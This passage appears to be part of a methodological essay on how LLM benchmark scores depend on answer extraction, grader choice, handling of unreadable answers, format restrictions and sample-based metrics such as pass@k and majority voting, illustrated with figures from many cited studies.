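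A first-number rule can work only because the second prompt makes the text much shorter. This kind of rule can still fail when the model doesn't choose a single answer. When asked what would be necessary for getting in shape, the model completed the sentence with "B, C, and D". The first-letter rule extracts B, the reference answer, so the response gets full credit even though it didn't choose a single option.

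Kojima and colleagues ran their main experiment on OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with two versions of the answer prompt. One named the expected format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is", and the other was "The answer is". The chain-of-thought versions of these prompts began with "Therefore". The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gain in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Direct, format named | With reasoning, format named | Gain | Direct, plain | With reasoning, plain | Gain |
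|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.8 | +42.1 | 54.3 | 52.3 | −2.0 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8 | 91.4 | +78.6 | 53.8 | 87.8 | +34.0 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 | 12.5 | 40.5 | +28.0 |
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 | 22.7 | 79.3 | +56.6 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 | 67.5 | +18.2 | 33.6 | 61.8 | +28.2 |

StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and Coin Flip asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. Random guessing would score about 50% on either, so a baseline of 12.7% suggests a problem other than poor reasoning. A model that answered every question would have to get about seven in eight wrong to score that low. It is much more likely that most of the completions contained no "yes" or "no" for the program to find. With the plain prompt, the baseline rose to 54.3% and the 42-point gain from reasoning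 disappeared.

So the StrategyQA results give no good evidence that step-by-step reasoning helped this model on that benchmark. Kojima and colleagues printed both sets of scores and wrote that the method brought no gains on commonsense tasks, which include StrategyQA. But a reader who saw only the first three columns would conclude that the method had more than quadrupled accuracy.

The same table is good evidence that chain of thought works on other tasks. The gains on GSM8K and MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, barely depend on the answer prompt. With the plain prompt, the gain on Coin Flip falls by more than half, but it is still 34 points over a baseline close to guessing. On Date Understanding, the plain prompt lowers the baseline's accuracy more than the reasoning method's, so the gain grows. Because the prompt's effect differs by task, no constant correction works for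 all of them. One reasonable way to summarize the results is to compare the methods using each one's better prompt, which leaves a gain of 0.5 points on StrategyQA, 37.6 on Coin Flip and 28.2 on GSM8K.

This experiment is less clean than Verma's in one respect, because a different answer prompt changes what the model writes as well as how easily a program can read it. Some of the change in measured accuracy may therefore come from different answers.

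### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A comparison can still be valid when the extraction rule is bad. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether models did well on GSM8K partly because its questions had leaked into their training data. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same style and difficulty, and looked for models that scored worse on it than on GSM8K.

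Their harness used the last-number rule. As a check, they had people extract the badly formatted answers of 11 models. Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 95.5% on GSM8K, moving from eighth place to second among the 11. Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 71.9% to 92.6%, but Llama 3 70B gained only about two points. The extraction errors usually occurred when a model stated its answer in a sentence and then added more information.

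The conclusion about overfitting stood, because the rule extracted the wrong answer from each model's output about as often on the new problems as on the old. Claude 3 Opus's score on GSM1k also rose, from 82.5% with automatic extraction to 95.2% with human extraction. It scored 2.3 points higher on the new problems than on the old with automatic extraction, and 0.3 points lower with human extraction. The gap between old and new scores changed by no more than 2.6 points for any of the 11 models, whereas the worst models in the full study scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues chose these 11 models for their high scores, so the check provides little evidence about the small Phi and Mistral models that showed the clearest overfitting.

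The errors cancelled because both sides used the same model and prompt format, and only the questions changed. If the form of the responses changes too, almost all the errors may occur on one side. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) has an extreme example, although it comes from training rather than prompting. The prompt told Qwen3-8B to end its solutions to MATH-500 problems with a line of the form "Answer: …", but earlier training had taught the model to put the answer in a box. Its measured accuracy was 18.55% with a scorer that read only the "Answer:" line, and 78.15% on the same responses when that scorer could fall back to boxed answers. It was 96.35% with the open-source library `math_verify`, which has its own extraction code and also recognises equal quantities written in different ways.

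The developers then trained the model to reason more briefly by having it imitate its own responses to a prompt that asked for concision. The trained model wrote plainer answers and used the "Answer:" line more often. Its score rose by 66 points to 84.97% on the scorer that read only this line, but fell by more than three points to 93.00% on `math_verify`.

Much of that fall was an extraction error too. Without a box, `math_verify` could parse numbers and simple arithmetic but not an answer such as "Evelyn" or "north". A second pass over the "Answer:" lines recovered 3.2 points for the trained model and at most 0.7 for the original. After this correction the two models are within about a point of each other, so the training shortened the responses by more than half with almost no loss of accuracy. A researcher with only one of the scorers would have reported either a very large improvement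 or a modest loss. A prompt that only asks for brevity could produce the same false differences, since the trained model's style came from such a prompt.

Smaller differences are harder to spot. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of compressing the intermediate results a model stores while generating text. A strict rule found no answer in 227 of 1,119 responses under one method and 256 under the other, a difference of 2.6 points. A last-number rule found an answer in all but one. The first method's lead under strict scoring depended on the choice of rule. Many reported gains from prompting are no larger than this 2.6-point parsing difference.

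### Using a model to find the answer

A model can extract answers from phrasings that no pattern covers. Jo and colleagues gave each reasoning model its original question and its full response, followed by the word "Answer:", and scored the text it generated next. Compared with the best pattern rule for each model, this raised MMLU accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 64.8% to 68.8% for R1-Llama-8B, a smaller DeepSeek model.

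Jo and colleagues read 300 responses on which the two methods disagreed, because a higher score doesn't prove that extraction is better. The second prompt matched their reading far more often. They also count in the method's favour that it ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, but this is weaker evidence because it assumes the ranking that the benchmark is supposed to test.

A second prompt is risky because it gives the model another chance to solve the problem. If the response to the baker problem concludes that there are 17 rolls and the model then writes 18 after "Answer:", the harness credits an answer that the response never gave. Jo and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. They had eight models extract answers from the same reasoning by R1-Llama-8B. The score was 67.5% with a one-billion-parameter model, 68.8% with R1-Llama-8B itself, and 72.5% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B,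 the stronger reader, presumably supplied some answers itself. When the reasoning came from Qwen3-32B, three very small models scored within a point of the 87.1% that Qwen3-32B got by reading its own reasoning, so most of its answers must have been easy to find in the text. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps, which at least keeps another model's knowledge out of the score.

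Some researchers train a separate model for extraction. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared one such model, xFinder, with pattern rules and human readers. They gave eight small models multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and had people extract the answers from 1,000 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

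When the prompt required a fixed answer format, agreement with people was 97.9 for the pattern rules and 98.4 for the larger version of xFinder, about the same as agreement between people (98.7). With a chain-of-thought prompt, agreement with people fell to 84.3 for the pattern rules and 89.7 for xFinder, while agreement between people fell only to 97.0. The software was missing answers that a careful reader could still find.

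The choice of extraction method changed whether chain of thought appeared to help. With pattern rules, the chain-of-thought prompt averaged 57.6% on MMLU-Redux and the fixed-format prompt 57.7%. With xFinder, they averaged 60.3% and 58.0%. The pattern rules found no answer in 8.2% of the chain-of-thought responses, compared with 0.6% of the fixed-format responses, which hid any benefit from the reasoning.

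The 2.3-point gain is not entirely trustworthy either, because xFinder tends to extract an answer where there is none. Molfese and colleagues built responses whose reasoning supported one option while the last line named another, which their human readers would have marked as having no valid answer. The larger xFinder marked only 1.9% of these as invalid, and 10.9% of responses that argued for several options in turn. Given deliberately ambiguous responses to MMLU-Redux questions, it picked a letter up to 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the extractor was evidently answering the questions itself. This raises *f*, the rate of false credit, most for the method whose responses are least clear.

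Extractor models can do better than this on other tasks. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark in formal logic, reports that its extractor was faithful to 98 to 99% of 100 sampled responses. GPT-4o flagged five possible errors, and a human reviewer confirmed one and found another ambiguous. In the confirmed case, the model revised part of its answer midway and the extractor missed the change. The reviewer checked only ten of the 95 responses that GPT-4o hadn't flagged, so the estimate depends on GPT-4o having missed few errors.

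### Reading the probabilities of the answer letters

For multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities of the answer letters avoids the search for an answer, but it assumes that the model would put its letter at the position scored. In an example from Molfese and colleagues, the question asked for a description of a desert environment. The model wrote a sentence about low rainfall and concluded that the most probable answer was C, which was correct, but the letter probabilities pointed to A. Requiring a format can make an answer easier to read but also make it worse. When a stricter prompt made the model reply "Answer: D.", the probabilities, the pattern rule, xFinder and the human reader all gave D as its answer, which was wrong.

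In Verma's MMLU experiment, a chat format pushed accuracy under this kind of scoring below random guessing on Qwen3-14B. The mismatch was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B and slight on Mistral-7B. Verma suggests that its size may depend on where the chat format places the answer, how the letters split into tokens, and how the developers trained the model, but didn't test these explanations. Reading a few generated replies before the full run would reveal a mismatch as large as Qwen's.

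A chain of thought has to come before the answer letter, so the harness can't score the letter at the first position of the reply. Researchers comparing prompting methods sometimes score the direct prompt from probabilities and the reasoning prompt from text, which changes the scoring along with the method. Jo and colleagues did this when they measured the benefit of reasoning on MMLU. Qwen3-32B scored 78.4% without reasoning, from probabilities, and 82.1% with it, from the best pattern rule, a gain of 3.7 points. Replacing the pattern score with the 87.1% from the second prompt more than doubles the gain, to 8.7 points, although the reasoning is the same.

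### Parse rate as a warning sign

The parse rate is the share of responses from which the extraction rule recovers any answer, right or wrong. It is trivial to compute, and Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, show why it should be reported with every accuracy figure. They tested whether terse writing saves money. In one prompt, they asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences, and in another they banned articles, prepositions and conjunctions. In both, they asked for a last line of the form "Answer: …".

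The terse prompt raised the measured accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-4-E4B on MMLU's science and mathematics questions from 36.5% to 71.9%, mostly because more answers could be extracted. The parse rate rose from 49% to 88%, and every response without a recognisable answer counted as wrong. Among the responses that could be parsed, accuracy was about 74% with full sentences and 82% with terse ones.

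The remaining difference isn't reliable evidence of better reasoning either, since the readable responses may have been to easier questions. If the rule never credits a wrong answer, a method's true accuracy is at least its measured accuracy, which assumes every unread response was wrong. It is at most the measured accuracy plus the share of unread responses, which assumes they were all right. For Gemma the range is 36.5% to 87.3% with full sentences and 71.9% to 84.0% with terse ones. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these figures which prompt led to more correct answers.

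Some of the missing answers may never have been generated. The generation cap was 400 tokens for full sentences and 300 for terse ones, and a long solution that reached the cap would have had no "Answer:" line. A low parse rate can mean either that the rule missed answers or that truncation cut them off, and the stop reason can distinguish the two.

Adeyemi and colleagues decided to report that a terse prompt beat the full-sentence one only if at least 95% of the answers to the full-sentence prompt could be parsed. Of their 80 combinations of model, benchmark and type of compression, 45 fell short of this threshold before any compression. In the worst case, the extraction rule could parse only 3.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to a set of commonsense questions. The threshold is useful, but if one method has a parse rate of 95% and the other 100%, parsing alone could still account for up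 to five points of difference. It is therefore worth reporting the rate for each method separately.

A high parse rate doesn't guarantee correct extraction. Almost every response to an arithmetic problem contains a number, so the last-number rule nearly always returns one. Verma's loose rule, which gave the 54.59% score, had the same fallback. A second check is to score the saved responses with two rules and, for each prompting method, read the responses on which the rules disagree. If most of the disagreements come from one method's responses, the choice of rule may explain part of the difference between the methods' scores.

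## Marking the extracted answer

A grader can mark a right answer wrong even when the extraction rule works perfectly. For example, if the rule returns 24.0 and the reference answer is 24, a grader that doesn't treat them as equal will reject the answer. False rejections like this lower *r* in the formula for measured accuracy. The grader can also give credit to a wrong answer, and these false acceptances raise *f*.

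### Four ways to compare answers

String matching is the exact match described earlier, usually after a clean-up that removes commas or units. Numeric comparison converts both answers to numbers and counts them as equal if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. Symbolic comparison treats both as algebraic expressions and checks whether their difference simplifies to zero, often using the open-source algebra library SymPy. A language model can also judge whether the two answers are equivalent, sometimes with the question included in its input.

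| Comparison | Rightly accepts | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | "24 rolls" for 24 | 0.5 for 1/2, and sometimes 24.0 for 24 | 24 minutes for 24 hours, if the clean-up strips units |
| Numeric tolerance | 24.0 for 24, 0.5 for 1/2 | *x* + 1 for 1 + *x*, which aren't numbers | 1,001 for 1,000, if the tolerance is 1% |
| Symbolic equivalence | 2√2 for √8 | 45° for π/4 | *x*² − 2*x* + 1 for (*x* − 1)², if the question asks for factors |
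| Model as grader | 45° for π/4 | A valid answer that differs from the reference | {1, 2} for {1, 2, 3} |

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that a rule-based grader rejected 45° because the reference answer was in radians. How much rounding a grader should accept depends on the question. The grader prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) accepts 6.69 for 6.7, which is reasonable for a physical quantity but not for an exact sum of money. Model graders can be too lenient with incomplete answers. When *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared several graders on the same answers, OpenAI's o3 was the most permissive and gave credit for sets that were only partly correct.

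Outside mathematics, researchers often have to decide what counts as the same answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including CTI-Bench, which has a task where the model names the hacking group behind an attack. The benchmark's code offers a strict score and a lenient one that also credits related groups. On the same 50 answers from Llama-3.3, the strict score was 44% and the lenient score 70%. In one disputed case, the model named Transparent Tribe and the reference answer was a related group, SideCopy. Either rule is defensible, but a reader who sees only "accuracy" can't tell which was used.

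### How often graders are wrong

String matching can miss a large share of correct answers. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, switching from string matching to `math_verify` raised MATH-500 accuracy by 18.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 22.8 points for Qwen3-14B, even after the scorer could read boxed answers. Some of the gain may come from the library's own extraction code. But on AIME, where all answers are whole numbers, the gain was only 1.3 to 3.3 points, which suggests that most of the MATH-500 gain came from fractions, roots and other expressions with several written forms.

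These errors affect some writing styles more than others, because string matching handles plain forms such as 1/2 better than elaborate typesetting. Even with boxed answers extracted for both models, the version of Qwen3-8B trained to be concise scored more than seven points higher than the original under string matching, but this lead disappeared when `math_verify` marked the answers.

*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face used the Math-Verify library to re-evaluate all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard on 1,324 hard competition problems. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or about 61 problems, and the top 20 on this benchmark changed drastically. The old grader had rejected 0.333333 for 1/3 and "k = 1" for 1, and it couldn't compare matrices. It also found no answer unless the response used a prescribed closing sentence. DeepSeek's models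 almost tripled their scores because the new code could read boxed answers, so the 4.66-point rise reflects both better extraction and better comparison.

Symbolic graders still reject correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested Math-Verify on responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, which agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Math-Verify accepted 95% of the correct answers on the MATH dataset, 88% on a harder collection called Skywork-OR1, and only 47% on a set that included physics and finance. About 98% or more of the answers it accepted were correct.

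The same experiments showed that rule-based graders rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. This could also put a better prompting method at a disadvantage if the grader marks the extra problems it solves inaccurately.

Model graders accept many of these answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested graders on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based grader built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% of them, while a model trained for grading accepted 78.7%. These percentages measure agreement with Gemini, so some of the rejected answers may have been wrong.

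The error rate of a model grader depends heavily on the kind of answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 and a rule-based grader agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 responses to questions with whole-number answers. GPT-5 marked 0.50% correct that the rule marked wrong, and the reverse happened on 0.19%. But whole-number answers are easy to grade, and the check excludes the messier 26% of responses to these questions that the rule couldn't parse.

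Results were much worse on legal questions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model grader with people on GPT-4o's answers. People accepted 72.0% of the answers and the grader accepted 62.1%. The published counts give *r* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.03, so the grader rejected about one in seven answers that people considered right, sometimes because they were not specific enough. A prompt that asks for short answers would probably lose more marks under this grader than one that asks for full explanations.

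*CulturalRiddles* (2026) found a similar problem with valid answers that differed from the reference. Individual graders rejected 25 to 29% of these, compared with about 5% of answers that people had labelled simply correct. Graders were also lenient with the strongest models, as two graders both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected and 6.9% of GPT-5.5's. The graders shared about two-thirds of their errors, so requiring them to agree would still leave many mistakes.

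Using a model only where rules fail can limit such errors. Huang and colleagues ran Math-Verify first and passed the answers it rejected to a model grader. With the grader from *General-Reasoner*, the share of correct answers accepted on Skywork-OR1 rose from 87.7% to 97.6%, while the share of accepted answers that were correct fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%. But several model graders, including this one, sometimes accepted empty or meaningless text. It is safer for the harness to mark blank answers wrong before they reach a model.

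*LogicSkills* separates extraction from marking. GPT-4o extracts a formula from the response, and a theorem prover then checks whether the formula is logically equivalent to the reference. GPT-4o almost always extracted the formula faithfully, but an extraction error can still cause a wrong mark.

### What to do with a missing answer

When extraction finds nothing, the harness can mark the response wrong, drop it from the average or query the model again. If a test has *n* questions and the harness extracts *v* answers, of which *c* are right, marking missing answers wrong gives a score of *c*/*n*, while dropping them gives *c*/*v*.

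Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. Method A gives a readable answer to every question and gets 54 easy and 10 hard ones right. Method B gives readable answers to all the easy questions but none of the hard ones, and gets 54 right. If missing answers count as wrong, A scores 64% and B scores 54%. If the harness drops missing answers, A still scores 64%, but B scores 54 out of 60, or 90%, which puts it 26 points ahead with ten fewer correct answers.

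Accuracy on readable answers is still worth reporting with the overall score because it helps explain changes in that score. *LogicSkills* trained a small Llama model on two logic tasks, and its accuracy on a third fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. The share of responses that chose an option fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those responses fell only from 37.7% to 35.0%. The overall score therefore fell mostly because the model chose an option less often.

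Repeating a request when the answer is unreadable gives some methods more attempts than others. If 20% of a method's responses are unreadable and the harness retries until it can extract an answer, the method needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 calls per question on average. The extra calls should count toward the method's budget. A retry may also change the answer itself as well as its formatting.

Berriche and colleagues found that dropping unreadable answers can greatly inflate published benchmark scores. In one AthenaBench task, the model reads about a software vulnerability and writes a CVSS vector, a standard code for its severity. The score is 100 × max(0, 1 − *d*/7.7), where *d* is the average distance between the predicted and reference severities. The released code dropped unreadable vectors, which affected nine of the ten models in the audit. When Berriche and colleagues re-scored the same outputs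 and gave each dropped vector the maximum deviation, those nine scores fell by a median of 55.9 points and by as much as 85.4. The size of these decreases depends on the choice to treat a missing answer as badly as the worst possible one, and they do not represent a loss of accuracy in the usual sense.

The choice can also reverse a ranking on ordinary accuracy. With unreadable answers left out, Llama-3.3 scored 66.1% on CTI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and the specialised model Foundation-Sec scored 32.9%. With those answers counted as wrong, Llama-3.3 scored 24.7% and Foundation-Sec 27.8%.

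Counting missing answers as wrong still gives a misleading score when the set-up is broken. On a CTI-Bench task about the causes of vulnerabilities, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. It scored 100.0% when missing answers were excluded and 0.2% when they were counted as wrong. After Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompt, generation settings and marking, it scored 70.9%. Neither original score was a useful estimate of the model's ability, and the 0.2% parse rate should have led to a new run.

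### Whether following a format is part of the task

There is a reasonable argument for marking answers wrong when a program can't read them, even if a person could. Many applications pass a model's output straight to another program. If that program needs a single number and receives a paragraph, it can't use the answer, however good the reasoning was.

This argument doesn't settle every case, as Hugging Face's leaderboard shows. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes passed on a report that the grader had marked correct answers invalid. The maintainers replied that the affected models didn't follow the format of the few-shot examples. When Hugging Face later changed the grader, it acknowledged that rejecting correct answers over their format was a problem for anyone who wanted to measure mathematical ability specifically.

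The right rule therefore depends on the claim. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks set out to test format, so their harness accepted any wording with the right meaning. They noted that a benchmark of format-following would need a different policy. Likewise, researchers who claim that a prompt improves reasoning should use a tolerant grader and report the parse rate separately. If they claim that a method works in an automated system, they should use that system's own parser and count every failure. They should choose the rule before they see the scores, since either one could favour their method.

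### The dispute over format restrictions

Requiring a format makes answers easier to read but might make them worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with structured formats, mainly JSON, which puts each piece of data in a named field. Some prompts only asked for JSON, and in other runs the provider's "JSON mode" enforced it. Scores on reasoning tasks were generally lower with these restrictions, and Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally did more harm. On some classification tasks, however, JSON mode matched or beat free text.

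Their results also point to causes other than the format itself. In the Last Letter task, where the model has to join the last letters of several names, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the model answered without a chain of thought.

Tam and colleagues argued that parsing errors were not the main cause, because Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on Last Letter although only 0.15% of its JSON responses were unreadable. That is convincing for this case but not for Claude 3 Haiku on GSM8K, which scored 86.5% with free text and 23.4% with a prescribed JSON layout, with 60% of its JSON responses unreadable. If the unreadable responses were as likely to be correct as the others, parsing failures alone would have cut accuracy from 86.5% to about 35%.

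Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 post on the blog of .txt, a company that develops structured-generation software and so had a stake in the result. Kurt mainly objected that the prompts differed. The free-text prompt described the expected output, but a JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told the model to use "the tool" without mentioning JSON, the required fields or any particular tool.

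The choice of parser also affected measured accuracy. Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers from free text. Kurt scored one set of their stored Llama 3 8B responses at 57% with that parser, 35% with a strict pattern and 61% with more flexible patterns. The 61% is somewhat inflated, because Kurt wrote the flexible patterns after looking at the responses that the strict one had missed.

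Kurt then reran Llama 3 8B with prompts that showed the required layout. Structured output scored slightly higher on all three tasks: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. Last Letter had only 150 questions, so its four-point lead is about six answers and could easily be due to chance. The rerun is good evidence that the set-up caused most of the large losses on these tasks, but weak evidence for Kurt's stronger claim that structured generation improves accuracy. Without software enforcing the format, switching from the free-text prompt to the JSON prompt raised Last Letter accuracy from 66% to 73%, a bigger gain than enforcement added to either prompt.

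Tam and colleagues' own test of GPT-4o mini supports part of Kurt's case. The test included a newer OpenAI feature that, unlike JSON mode, guarantees a prescribed layout.

| Task | Free text (%) | JSON mode (%) | Guaranteed layout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Last Letter | 83.1 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

The guaranteed layout is stricter than JSON mode but scored higher on every task, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that stricter formats do more harm. Free text still led on two of the three tasks, but only by about one to three points, and scores varied by several points between prompts. Format restrictions may still lower accuracy slightly.

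*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the loss by letting the model reason in free text until it produces a trigger token, and only then enforcing a format. Tam and colleagues had tried a similar separation with two calls, one to answer in free text and one to convert the answer, and found almost the same accuracy as with free text for most models. Either design can give every prompting method a readable final answer without forcing its reasoning into a fixed layout, although the second call takes extra compute.

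## What the number of samples does to a score

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt. A researcher draws five responses, and the harness extracts and grades all of them perfectly. The expected score on that question can be 16%, 30% or 83%, depending on how the harness combines the responses.

### Measuring more precisely or answering better

Some researchers draw several responses to each question only to measure accuracy more precisely. With sampling, a model can be right on one run and wrong on the next, so a score from one response per question is noisy. Averaging over more responses reduces the noise but doesn't change the expected score, which is still the accuracy a user would get by asking once. If *p* is the chance of a right answer, the average over *k* independent responses to one question has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*).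 For *p* = 0.3, that is 46 percentage points with one response, 20 with five and 3 with 200.

In other experiments the extra responses are part of the method. Self-consistency might draw 40 responses and return one answer, so a user has to generate 40 responses to get the reported accuracy. In this case the sample count changes the expected score as well as the noise.

Results with very different sample counts can therefore be comparable, as long as the samples are used only to measure accuracy. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), most developers of code-writing models report single-response accuracy but estimate it from different numbers of responses. StarCoder's developers, for example, drew 200 per problem from open models and 20 from models they could reach only through a paid interface. Both sample counts give estimates of the same quantity, though the estimate from 20 has about three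 times as much sampling noise. A vote over 200 responses and a vote over 20, however, are different methods, so their scores measure different quantities.

### Four ways to score five responses

The table gives the expected results for the 30% question with five independent responses.

| Score | What counts as success | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Each right response counts separately | 30% |
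| pass@5 | At least one of the five responses is right | 83.2% |
| Majority vote | The most common answer is right | 16.3%, if all wrong responses give the same answer |
| Best-of-5 | The response that a model or scoring function chooses is right | 30% for a random choice, 83.2% for a perfect one |

All five responses are wrong with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168, so pass@5 is 1 − 0.168 = 0.832. If the wrong responses all agree, the right answer needs at least three of the five votes to win, which happens with probability 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163. Voting therefore lowers this model's accuracy from 0.3 to 0.163, because the wrong answer usually gets more votes.

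Pass@5 is the highest of the four scores because it counts a question as correct if any of the five responses is right. A user benefits from this only if they can tell which response is right. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can, but someone who asks how many rolls the baker has and gets the answers 18, 9 and 33 can't tell which one to accept.

A best-of-N score depends on how well one response is chosen from the N. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, using HumanEval and Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for writing Python. With one response per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100, at least one response passed the tests on 77.5% of problems. Picking the response with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, so this rule captured only about a sixth of the possible gain. Picking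 by total log-probability, which penalizes long programs, could do slightly worse than picking at random.

These differences are large enough to outweigh a difference between models. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one response and 70.2% with 100. Codex-S, a further-trained version of Codex, did better at both sample counts, solving 37.7% with one response. A reader who compared that 37.7% with Codex's 70.2% would wrongly conclude that the extra training had made the model much worse.

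### Estimating pass@k

If each response to a question has probability *p* of being correct, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out. In practice *p* is unknown, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. The simplest method is to draw exactly *k* responses and check whether any is correct, but the estimate is noisy because each question scores only 0 or 1.

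Chen and colleagues draw a larger number *n* of responses, count the *c* that are right, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random selection of *k* contains no right answer. With ten responses, three of them right, and *k* = 5, the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 91.7%. Another ten responses from the same model might give a lower figure. The estimator is unbiased because its average over many repetitions equals the true value, which is 83.2% if *p* is really 0.3. The harness averages the estimates over all questions to get the benchmark score. Chen and colleagues used *n* = 200 for values of *k* up to 100.

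Substituting the observed share *c*/*n* for *p* in the simple formula gives a result that is too low on average. With *p* = 0.3 and five responses, this shortcut averages 68.9% instead of 83.2%. The formula's curve flattens as *p* rises, so overestimating *p* raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

The estimator assumes that the *n* responses are independent attempts at the same question. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) addresses a misuse in which *n* is the number of test cases run on a single program. Suppose one program passes three of ten tests. Putting those numbers into the formula with *k* = 5 gives 91.7% again, although the model made only one attempt and the program failed.

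Pass@k also depends on how a model's successes are spread over the questions. If one model has a 50% chance on every question and another always solves half of them and never solves the rest, both have an average accuracy of 50%, but pass@5 is 96.9% for the first and 50% for the second. Pass@k is therefore useful for finding out whether a model can ever reach an answer, but a prompting method can raise it without raising average accuracy, by making the responses more varied.

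### Scattered answers, ties and unreadable votes

The 16.3% for the majority vote applies when all the wrong responses give the same answer. If the wrong responses are spread over several answers, the right answer needs fewer votes to win. In the next table, *p* stays at 0.3 and only the distribution of the wrong responses changes. Ties are broken at random.

| Wrong answers | Vote over 5 responses | Vote over a very large number |
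|---|---|---|
| All the same | 16.3% | 0% |
| Two, equally common | 27.9% | 0% |
| Three, equally common | 33.5% | 100% |
| All different | 54.4% | 100% |

With two equally common wrong answers, each has a probability of 0.35, still more than the right answer's 0.3. With three, each has about 0.23, so the right answer becomes the most likely one. Average accuracy is 30% and pass@5 is 83.2% in every row, so you can't predict from either figure whether voting will help.

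Ties matter a lot when there are few responses. In the last row, the right answer appears two or more times with probability 47.2% and wins outright. It appears exactly once with probability 36.0%, which produces a five-way tie. A random choice then picks it a fifth of the time, adding 7.2 points. A harness that gave credit whenever one of the tied answers was right would report a majority-vote score of 83.2%, the same as pass@5.

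A vote over two responses takes twice as many calls as a single response but is no more accurate on average if the harness breaks ties at random. If each response is independently right with probability *p*, both are right with probability *p*², and exactly one is right with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The second case is a tie, which the vote gets right half the time, so its expected accuracy is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*.

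The harness also needs a rule for responses with no readable answer. Suppose two of five responses to the baker's question give 18 and the extraction rule finds nothing in the other three. If the harness ignores the unreadable responses, 18 wins. If it treats "no answer" as a candidate, "no answer" wins three to two and the question counts as wrong. Ignoring unreadable responses is usually more sensible, but a method with a 60% parse rate then has only three votes on average when its sample count is five.

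Different ways of writing the same answer can split the vote too. Say the right answer is one half and the responses give 1/2, 0.5, `\frac{1}{2}`, 2 and 2. Three of the five are right, but if the harness compares the extracted strings, 2 wins with two votes. Even a grader that accepts all three forms can't correct this, because it receives only the winner. The harness has to group equivalent answers before it counts them.

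### Temperature

Voting and pass@k both need responses that differ. Under greedy decoding, a vote over 40 responses should return the same answer as a single response. A higher temperature makes the responses more varied but tends to make each one less reliable.

The best temperature depends on the sample count. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8. Running everything at 0.8 overstates the gain from extra samples, because the single-response score could have been higher at 0.2. Comparing a greedy response with a vote over sampled responses avoids that problem, but it changes both the decoding method and the sample count.

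### When the best prompt depends on the sample count

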